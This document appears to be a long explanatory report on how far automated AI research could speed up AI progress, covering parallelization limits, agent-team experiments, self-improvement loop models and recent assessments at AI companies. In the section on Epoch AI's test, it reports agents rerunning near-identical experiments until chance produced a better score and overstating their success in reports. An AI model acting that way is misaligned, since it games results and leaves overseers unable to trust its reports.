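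The same formula applies whenever only part of a job is sped up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses it to calculate that if AI makes 40% of scientific research 90 times as fast, research as a whole gets done only about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 67%. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, since the bottlenecks may change. The formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. A lab with a hundred times as many workers might test a hundred times as many designs instead of finishing the original list sooner.

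Faster copies have an advantage over more copies because they also shorten the serial thinking. If a job is all thinking, one copy running ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten copies at the original speed give only the 5.3-fold gain. But a developer can use different speeds for different parts of a project. Suppose a project needs a million tokens of reasoning that one copy must write in order, followed by 50 billion tokens that any number of copies can share. On the 1,000 chips in the table, copies running at 50 tokens a second finish in about ten and a half hours, and copies running at 174 take almost 16 hours. If the developer runs one copy at 240 tokens a second for the serial part and then switches to 56,000 copies at 50, the project takes just over six hours.

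### Parallelization technology

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers is unlikely to speed up progress without limit. Economists who model automated research usually assume that it could, even if each doubling of researchers adds less than the last. Trammell starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A country with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery.

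Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example.

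Usable research effort is then either the effort available or the most that this technology can put to use at once, whichever is smaller. If a company can run 10,000 AI researchers but can organise only 2,000, the other 8,000 add nothing.

Two things limit how much parallel work can speed up AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, because each adjustment of a model's parameters during training starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but shortening each run takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. Trammell expects AI systems to find this much easier than people do, since new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. That could produce a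 large one-time jump when AI takes over from human researchers.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose, as a made-up example, that every hundredfold improvement in technology makes further progress 100 times as hard but provides 10,000 times as much research effort, because it produces more and better AI researchers. Suppose also that the researchers are already at the ceiling.

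| Trammell's case | Rise in the ceiling | Rise in usable effort | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ceiling keeps up with research effort | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 100 times as fast |
| 2. Ceiling rises faster than technology but more slowly than effort | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 10 times as fast |
| 3. Ceiling rises only fast enough for steady growth | 100-fold | 100-fold | unchanged |

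In the first case, the usual models are right, and progress explodes if they predict it. In the second, it still explodes, but later. In the third, automation may raise progress to a higher steady rate without further acceleration, as when an economy's growth rises from 2% to 20% and stays there.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than any limit on organising them, so history provides little evidence about the ceiling. Trammell also writes that the key parameter "has barely been studied". An experiment could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time and record when extra agents begin to duplicate work. If the time varied, researchers could mistake the growing difficulty of the problem for a failure to work in parallel.

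### A hundred copies with the same blind spot

Trammell considers the similarity between copies of today's models a severe limitation. Even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, they would all tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

Statistics gives a measure of the loss. Suppose n copies each estimate how promising an experiment is, and the company averages their estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the average is only as accurate as that of

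n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r at 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. With r at 0.5, even a million copies are worth only two. The formula covers averaging, so it does not apply to a search in which one copy's lucky idea is enough and a computer can recognise it. But copies with the same habits will also tend to have the same ideas.

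*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked as a team on the later stages of training a language model. Within the first hour, all four had built on the same public collection of worked reasoning. This may have been good judgement, because the alternatives they tried later scored lower. The agents shared a clearer weakness in how they checked their data. They noticed when it had the wrong format, length or difficulty but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. A fifth copy would probably have neglected that check too. The agents still built on one another's work, and after hour 21 every new best model combined training by several of them.

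The similarity need not be permanent. Trammell points out that neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so further training might eventually make a group of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size. Greater variety would also reduce the copies' advantage of understanding one another from the start.

### Teams against single agents

Experiments on small teams show that how they compare with a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the members worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals or did both. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The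 changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

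Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third studied its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third member did anything useful.

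Communication between agents also used up the token budget. A single agent took about seven turns per task, while the teams took between 11 and 44. With around 4,800 tokens for each attempt, that leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team with the most turns. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the trend Kim and colleagues fitted predicts 157 turns for a team of ten.

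They also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems, because there was less left to gain. This threshold is less certain than the contrast between finance and Minecraft, since the statistical evidence weakened when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The budgets were tiny by current standards, the models dated from 2025, and no team had more than nine members. The results come from short jobs that left agents little room to communicate, unlike the work of agents that run for days.

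Comparisons need equal budgets because a team that uses more computation should do better even if teamwork contributes nothing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well or better, except when the researchers made it harder for a model to use the text it was given. Many reported gains from teamwork probably came from extra computation.

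Parallel work can still beat serial work on a fixed budget when the task is a search. *AIRA_2* (2026) is a system in which agents write machine-learning programs, test them and improve the best ones. Given the same total of 144 chip-hours, it scored 7.5 percentile points higher on eight chips than on one. The eight-chip run lasted only 18 hours, but it began with a wider variety of programs, while the single-chip run refined a few. The advantage depended on agents building on each other's work. When eight chips produced every program from scratch, results levelled off at a lower score.

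Using several agents at once has produced mixed results in AI research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks, including a programming-contest problem, where the margin was 21%. They brought no gain on the fourth task, which was to improve the training of a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports more success with a similar training task. Its agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. They found seven improvements across different parts of the problem, whereas a single agent pursued one direction at a time. Dividing the agents by specialty may have helped, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

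Progress in the first of these studies also leveled off as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, agents that periodically discarded their sessions finished 15% ahead of ordinary parallel agents. Agents getting stuck in their own earlier thinking may therefore explain part of the apparent limit on teamwork.

Extra workers can speed up physical experiments when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot, tested its own idea and copied successful methods from the others. Adding both agents and robots sharply cut the time needed to find a reliable way to do a task. Because the number of robots also grew, this result shows that the work could be divided, but does not show that a team makes better use of the same resources. In *AutoScientists*, each experiment took five minutes on one chip, so a hundred experiments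 run one after another would take just over eight hours. If each took a week, they would take almost two years.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The largest well-documented team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that it doesn't have to, because speeds in the fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. It used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages.

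Each agent wrote an average of 13 million tokens. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have averaged 41 tokens a second each, but OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through, so their real speed was probably higher. A single agent writing 41 tokens a second would have needed about a century to produce as much text as the whole group, and one writing 300 a second would have needed almost 14 years. The agents sent only one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they spent very little of their effort communicating, unlike the small teams in Minecraft.

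The run therefore shows that a group can turn a very large amount of parallel thinking into a single deep result within days. It also puts an upper limit on how much of the reasoning had to be done in sequence. At 100 tokens a second, the longest possible unbroken chain of reasoning in 88 hours is 32 million tokens, about a four-thousandth of what the group wrote.

OpenAI's result does not show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. The company did not report a comparison with a smaller group given more time, or with one agent running much faster, and nobody knows how much of the 130 billion tokens went into dead ends or repeated work. Shortly before, nearly 100 of its agents had settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, an Anthropic model greatly improved a partial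 result on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. The model coordinated about 60 agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of OpenAI's total. The problems and models were different, so this comparison can't show the best team size, but a major result clearly does not always take thousands of agents.

Some of the coordination that Trammell describes came from people and software outside the group of agents. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, suggested that they try different approaches, and used another AI system to pass the most useful ideas between them. The staff also supplied the earlier result on frictionless fluids and switched to a better version of the model during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego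 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using the same strategy with AI models and had already solved related problems. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their work but denies having seen it.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to divide, because agents can try many approaches without waiting for an experiment and a computer can check the final proof. But some stages still had to follow others. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took a further 17 hours, so even an instant discovery would have made the whole project only about six times as fast if that stage had stayed the same. Human understanding takes longer still. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had more results than they could check. They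 estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, but when agents produce results faster than anyone can judge them, the delay only moves to the review stage.

### A company with one week

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to estimate how much a whole AI company would gain from automated researchers, which neither the small teams nor the Navier–Stokes run measures. In this thought experiment, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that have the same total computation but very different staff.

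| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | typical for a leading AI company | the usual range, including some of the best | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

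AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, partly because they work round the clock. They do 50 years of work in one year. To them, the company's 10 million chips would seem 50 times as slow, so the table lists 200,000 chips instead.

Greenblatt and Lifland first compare SlowCorp with NormalCorp. SlowCorp has a week instead of a year, a fifth of the staff and no outstanding researchers. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, it should also speed up progress by at least ten times. Their best guess is about 20 times.

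This estimate already includes a heavy penalty for parallel work, since it assumes that having 50 times as many staff is worth only as much as making the same staff about three times as productive. Together with the 50-fold increase in speed, that would be a 160-fold gain in labour, even before counting the researchers' higher quality. A 20-fold speed-up therefore assumes that limited computation for experiments removes most of that gain.

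The penalty also explains why they imagine fast researchers instead of a larger number of slow ones. In the scenario, each AI researcher runs on about ten chips, so 200,000 researchers use two million chips, a fifth of the company's total. The same chips could run ten million copies at human speed. Under the penalty they assume, 50 times as many copies help about as much as a threefold increase in speed, so the faster copies contribute far more to research.

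One objection is that losing something can hurt more than gaining it helps. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow very little wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land won't produce a hundred times the crop. AI companies may already have roughly the right balance of researchers and chips, in which case extra researchers would soon have too few chips to work with. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computation used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and has remained useful, so there is probably no narrow balance that researchers must keep. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and who could use the same argument to doubt, wrongly, that human speed would help them.

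In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader raised an objection that is harder to answer. Research may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that number has not grown with total computation because the largest models have grown too. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. GPT-2, for example, was too weak to learn to reason, so researchers could hardly have used it to discover how to train reasoning models. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model, giving up perhaps four years' worth of progress, and run many experiments close to that size. The reader thought this plausible.

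People may also underestimate SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a normal training run for a leading model takes longer than the entire week it has. A company that had always worked under these limits would have developed faster training methods and automated more of its experiments. If so, SlowCorp would do better than expected, which would weaken the matching argument for AutomatedCorp. The thought experiment also assumes that the AI researchers are varied enough to find the best ideas, and Trammell regards lack of variety as a serious problem with current copies.

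People who work in AI have given similar but more cautious estimates. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) asked five researchers from leading companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They expected progress to become only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time and chips. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold gain means that the copies cannot shorten about 5% of the work, and a twofold gain means about half. The five researchers came from the interviewers' own networks and stressed how uncertain they were, so their estimates can't settle which figure is closer.

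### What a team of specialists saves

A team of specialists can reduce the trade-off between breadth and speed, because no member has to process all the others' knowledge for every token. Suppose each of ten specialist models has 70 billion parameters, with 50 billion for what every member needs, such as language and basic reasoning, and 20 billion for its specialty. A single dense model with the same knowledge would need 250 billion parameters. It would do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per token as a specialist and, by the square-root rule, take about 1.9 times as long.

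The team uses less computation than the single model only if it writes fewer than 3.6 times as many tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members debated as equals took 3.6 times as many turns as a single agent, and the two designs with a coordinator took even more. If the turns were equally long, a debating team would use as much computation as the single model, and a team with a coordinator would use more. Teams whose members never talked took only 1.6 times as many turns but had the lowest success rate of any design. On short tasks, coordination can therefore use up all the computation that a team of specialists saves by keeping its members small.

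On long tasks, the balance can be much better. If each member can write 48,000 tokens between messages, as OpenAI's agents did on average, messages use only a small part of the budget. Specialists then let a team avoid the conflict between breadth and speed, but not the conflict between depth and a prompt answer when each step depends on the last. A mixture-of-experts model makes much of the same saving inside a single system, without turning its knowledge into messages.

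Specialists can also miss ideas that fall between their fields, just as a model that looks facts up cannot search for a theorem it has never encountered. A team needs either a member who knows enough about other fields to suspect a connection, or a habit of sharing ideas widely, which takes up everyone's time.

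## What the trade-offs do to a self-improvement loop

Longer reasoning, larger models and coordination between agents all take time, and in a self-improvement loop a delay in one improvement delays every later one. A trade-off can stop a loop or only slow it, depending on how much each round adds to ability and how the length of the rounds changes.

### Rounds that shrink

The philosopher Toby Ord built a model around these two quantities in August 2026. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a loop has ability Aₙ after n rounds, and the nth round takes a generation time Tₙ. Ord proves that ability grows without bound in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

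1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. Aₙ eventually passes every level, however high.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and their combined gains raise ability past every level.

The total time can grow without limit even if each round is shorter than the last. If rounds take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a hundred rounds take 5.2 months and a million take 14.4, and the total eventually exceeds any limit. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds two months. Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

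The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount of ability in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

Most earlier models do not show this because they treat improvement as continuous. In a continuous model where ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, ability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements instead arrive once per unit of time, and each adds the square of the current ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability is finite at every date.

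Ord doesn't expect anything real to become infinite. A model that reaches infinity must stop describing the world before that point, although it may describe a large part of the rise. The result is useful because it separates two kinds of very fast growth and shows that the more extreme kind depends on generation time.

### Three loops

In this example, each round multiplies ability by 1.5, and the first round takes six months. The table shows how many months a given number of rounds takes, depending on how the length of a round changes.

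| Rounds | Ability | Always six months | Each 20% shorter | 20% shorter, down to one month | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 30 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 58 | 60 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 95.6 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 120 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 344 |
| 40 | 11 million | 240 | just under 30 | 57.0 | 2,656 |

If the first round takes 6 months and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before, the total time never exceeds 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 months, however many rounds there are. After t months, ability is (1 − t/30)^(−1.82) times its starting level, which becomes infinite at 30 months. But the 40th round would have to take 44 minutes, including any training and testing.

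If the rounds shorten in the same way but can't take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after nine rounds, at about 26 months. From then on, ability grows exponentially, by a factor of 1.5 every month. This is still extremely fast, multiplying ability by 130 in a year, compared with 2.25 for six-month rounds.

In the last column, each round needs deeper thinking than the one before and takes 10% longer. After n rounds, the elapsed time in months is t = 60(1.1ⁿ − 1), so 1.1ⁿ = 1 + t/60. Since 1.5 equals 1.1 to the power 4.25, ability is

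A(t) = (1 + t/60)^4.25.

This growth is slower than exponential. Ability rises about 7% a month at first and 3.5% a month after five years, and the rate keeps falling. Twenty rounds take almost 29 years instead of ten. But ability never reaches a ceiling, so a trade-off between speed and quality can change the kind of growth without stopping it.

### A fixed trade-off and a worsening one

A trade-off alone is not enough for the last case, however. Suppose that a developer can choose how long each round lasts and that longer rounds produce larger improvements.

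| Length of round | Ability multiplied by | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.15 | 1.75 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.25 times |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 1.8 times |

A hurried round produces a worse successor, so the trade-off is real. But if the table stays the same from one generation to the next, the developer chooses six months every time, and ability grows exponentially. A fixed trade-off makes growth slower, but it is still exponential.

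Making a six-month round 10% longer is worthwhile only if it raises the improvement from a factor of 1.5 to more than 1.5^1.1, or 1.56. If each round were 10% longer than the last and its improvement factor were the previous one raised to the power of 1.1, the tenth round would last 14 months and multiply ability by 2.6, and growth would still be exponential. In the case with slower growth, the rounds lengthen but each still multiplies ability by only 1.5. The same gain takes more and more thinking, so the trade-off gets worse over time. Kelly and Hoel argue that a trade-off exists, but to predict this kind of slowdown they would also have to show that it worsens with each generation.

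### Research effort instead of rounds

Economists usually leave generation time out of their models of the loop and focus on how much research each improvement takes. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which extends earlier work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI company that has automated all its research and has a fixed number of chips. AI software then improves only through research labour and experiments, and better software supplies more research labour.

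Let S be the efficiency of the software. With the chips held constant, their equations reduce to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β).

The exponent has three parts. The first, α, is the share of progress that depends on labour, and the rest depends on computation for experiments. The second, λ, reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the progress, and the lower λ is, the more effort researchers lose to duplication and coordination. The third, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

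Better software therefore speeds up research by supplying labour, but slows it down because fewer easy ideas are left. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio λα/β the returns to research, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

They assume that efficiency has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The next table sets λα to 0.3 for illustration and leaves out any upper limit on software.

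| Returns r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 11 days | 189 days |
| 1 | the same | 11 days | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 11 days | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 11 days | 3 days |

The lowest and highest values of r are the ends of the estimated range, and 1.2 is the median. The estimated chance that progress accelerates at first is about 60%.

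Software can't improve forever on fixed chips, so they also assume that r falls steadily with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and from then on progress slows. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, progress would accelerate for only the first five or six.

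Their simulations give a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would. They describe these figures as largely guesswork, mainly because nobody knows where the ceiling is. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect less progress, and doubt that such an explosion would last for more than a factor of ten.

### Where speed and quality enter

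The equation represents labour as one quantity, proportional to S, with no separate terms for speed, depth or breadth. An improvement that makes researchers faster therefore counts the same as one that lets the company run more of them. For example, Davidson and Houlden count 30 copies of each human researcher, all running at 30 times human speed, as 900 times as much labour.

But the form of the labour matters a lot when parallel work carries a penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that the value of a group grows with the square root of its size. Then 900 copies at human speed are worth 30 researchers. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed are worth about 164 (5.5 × 30), and a single copy at 900 times human speed is worth 900 if its work consists entirely of thinking. A loop that turns its gains into serial speed would therefore accelerate more than one that turns them into copies.

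A smarter researcher similarly counts as the number of ordinary copies that would make the same progress. With λ at 0.5, a researcher three times as productive is worth nine copies, because nine copies together do only three times the work of one. Davidson and Houlden adjust their estimate of r to allow for AI becoming smarter over time. They also expect an AI as good as the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

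Converting quality into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers makes it easy to put into an equation, but the conversion fails if no number of them would have had the necessary idea. Counting copies may then understate what a better successor adds.

Davidson and Houlden also quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain in effective compute might make possible. Effective compute combines the number of operations with how efficiently the software uses them. Greenblatt guesses that the gain would allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If these factors simply multiply, the copies and their speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for better thinking. In this scenario the developer still has to divide the gain among the number of copies, their speed and the quality of their thinking, but the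 gain is large enough to increase all three.

The same choice affects generation time. If a new method halves the computation that training needs, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Suppose efficiency doubles every round and the developer splits the gain equally, so that each training run takes 29% less time and still uses 1.4 times as much effective compute. If the whole round shrank at that rate from a first round of six months, infinitely many rounds would fit into about 20 months. If the developer instead used the whole gain to improve quality, rounds would stay at six months and growth could never become infinite in a finite time. The developer therefore has some control over the shape of the growth until rounds can't get any shorter.

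### Harder ideas and fixed hardware

Rising difficulty is a separate objection that is easy to confuse with the trade-offs. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements become harder to find, so research slows down unless the effort keeps growing. This differs from a trade-off, which forces a developer to give up one quality for another, because later improvements take more work even if the developer gives up nothing.

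Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it does not show that a loop would fizzle out. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. For the pace to stay steady, the returns to research must have been around five. If chips had supplied the researchers, and labour had doubled each time transistors did, labour would have grown much faster than difficulty. That calculation leaves out factories and equipment, which better chips don't automatically provide.

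Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced only steady, linear gains in abilities such as chess. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by rating and exponentially by odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so claims about diminishing returns need to specify the scale. But switching between a quantity and its logarithm can't change whether it grows without bound by a certain date.

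An agent needs to predict the results of its actions. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that, with fixed hardware and data, an agent can improve these predictions only so far by rewriting its own software. Beyond that, it needs more observations or more computation. He concluded that policy should concentrate on who can collect and store data.

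In terms of the frontier, Benthall describes where self-improvement ends if resources never grow. The argument is convincing within that limit, but Benthall doesn't say how far today's systems are from that point. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a system trained with 10²⁸ operations could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it merely matched how efficiently people learn. A self-improving system could also obtain more chips and run new experiments, in which case its resources would not be fixed.

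### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the opposite in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His central question is how much further a system improves when it reinvests a gain in its own intelligence. If each gain leads to another k times as large, and k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. That is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

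Part of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Within a few million years, the brains of human ancestors grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to more than three times that size, while the slow process of mutation and selection stayed the same. If each step towards greater intelligence had been far harder to find than the last, progress should have stalled, but it seems to have continued. Evolution also did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, whereas AI systems that do AI research would get better at it as they built better successors.

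Fossils are indirect evidence for this, because they record brain size, not how much searching each improvement took. Language and culture may also have made each gain in intelligence more useful, so that larger brains remained an advantage even as improvements became harder to find. The evolutionary record is evidence against the idea that returns must collapse just above the level of an ape, but it provides little evidence about returns above the human level.

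Davidson and Houlden quote Yudkowsky's range for the duration of an intelligence explosion, which runs from years down to seconds. Much of this range comes from how long each generation takes. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each generation of neutrons was only about 0.06% larger than the one before, but a generation lasted around a tenth of a second, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If each generation had lasted six months, doubling would have taken almost 600 years.

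### Can AI invent a training method?

The models assume that AI can do the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether it could carry out a whole project by asking agents to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI judged the results against a real method that the agents had never seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). In that method, a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes.

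Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Its method also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes the rules allowed, Sol's gain fell to 15% of the human method's.

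This is a small example of a trade-off inside the loop. Sol's method got better results from each stretch of training, but part of the benefit disappeared once the comparison accounted for how long the training took. The human researchers' method gave a larger gain in the same comparison, so Sol's method was also well inside the frontier.

Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they overstated their success in their reports. A person would have to check such work line by line, which adds a slow human step to every round. Later models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

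*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on a project in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, but they knew that AI had written them, which may have made their reviews harsher. More time would not necessarily have helped, because each agent finished with hours to spare and more than half of its budget for AI use unspent. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day, often because of poor data, and never changed course. They had room to think more deeply, but lacked judgement about which direction deserved more thought.

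Both tests are small, and Epoch AI notes that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The tests count against the claim that AI could already run a self-improvement loop alone, but they are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up a loop in which people choose the directions and check the results.

### A doubling of the pace

That kind of loop is already running. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in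 computing did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers that share very uncertain.

Even a doubling requires a large change in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it in three steps:

1. Growth in training computation produces part of all progress and has not sped up. To double the overall pace, better methods must therefore arrive two to three times as fast.
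2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra compares this with giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, which is very different from giving each of them nine assistants. With the square-root penalty used earlier, matching a tenfold rise in speed would take 100 times as many people.

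Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement adds little support, because METR considers these quick, informal answers very weak evidence. But the calculation shows how bottlenecks can reduce an enormous gain in thinking to a modest gain in progress without eliminating it.

The AI Futures Project used METR's figures in a forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculates that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the group's well-known scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly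 as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published 11 months earlier, the expected date for fully automated coding was three to five years later than in the group's previous model. A large part of that change came from a lower estimate of how much partial automation speeds up research, and the new forecast raises that estimate. Forecasts of a particular year don't deserve much confidence, because this estimate can move the date by years and the best evidence for it is secret.

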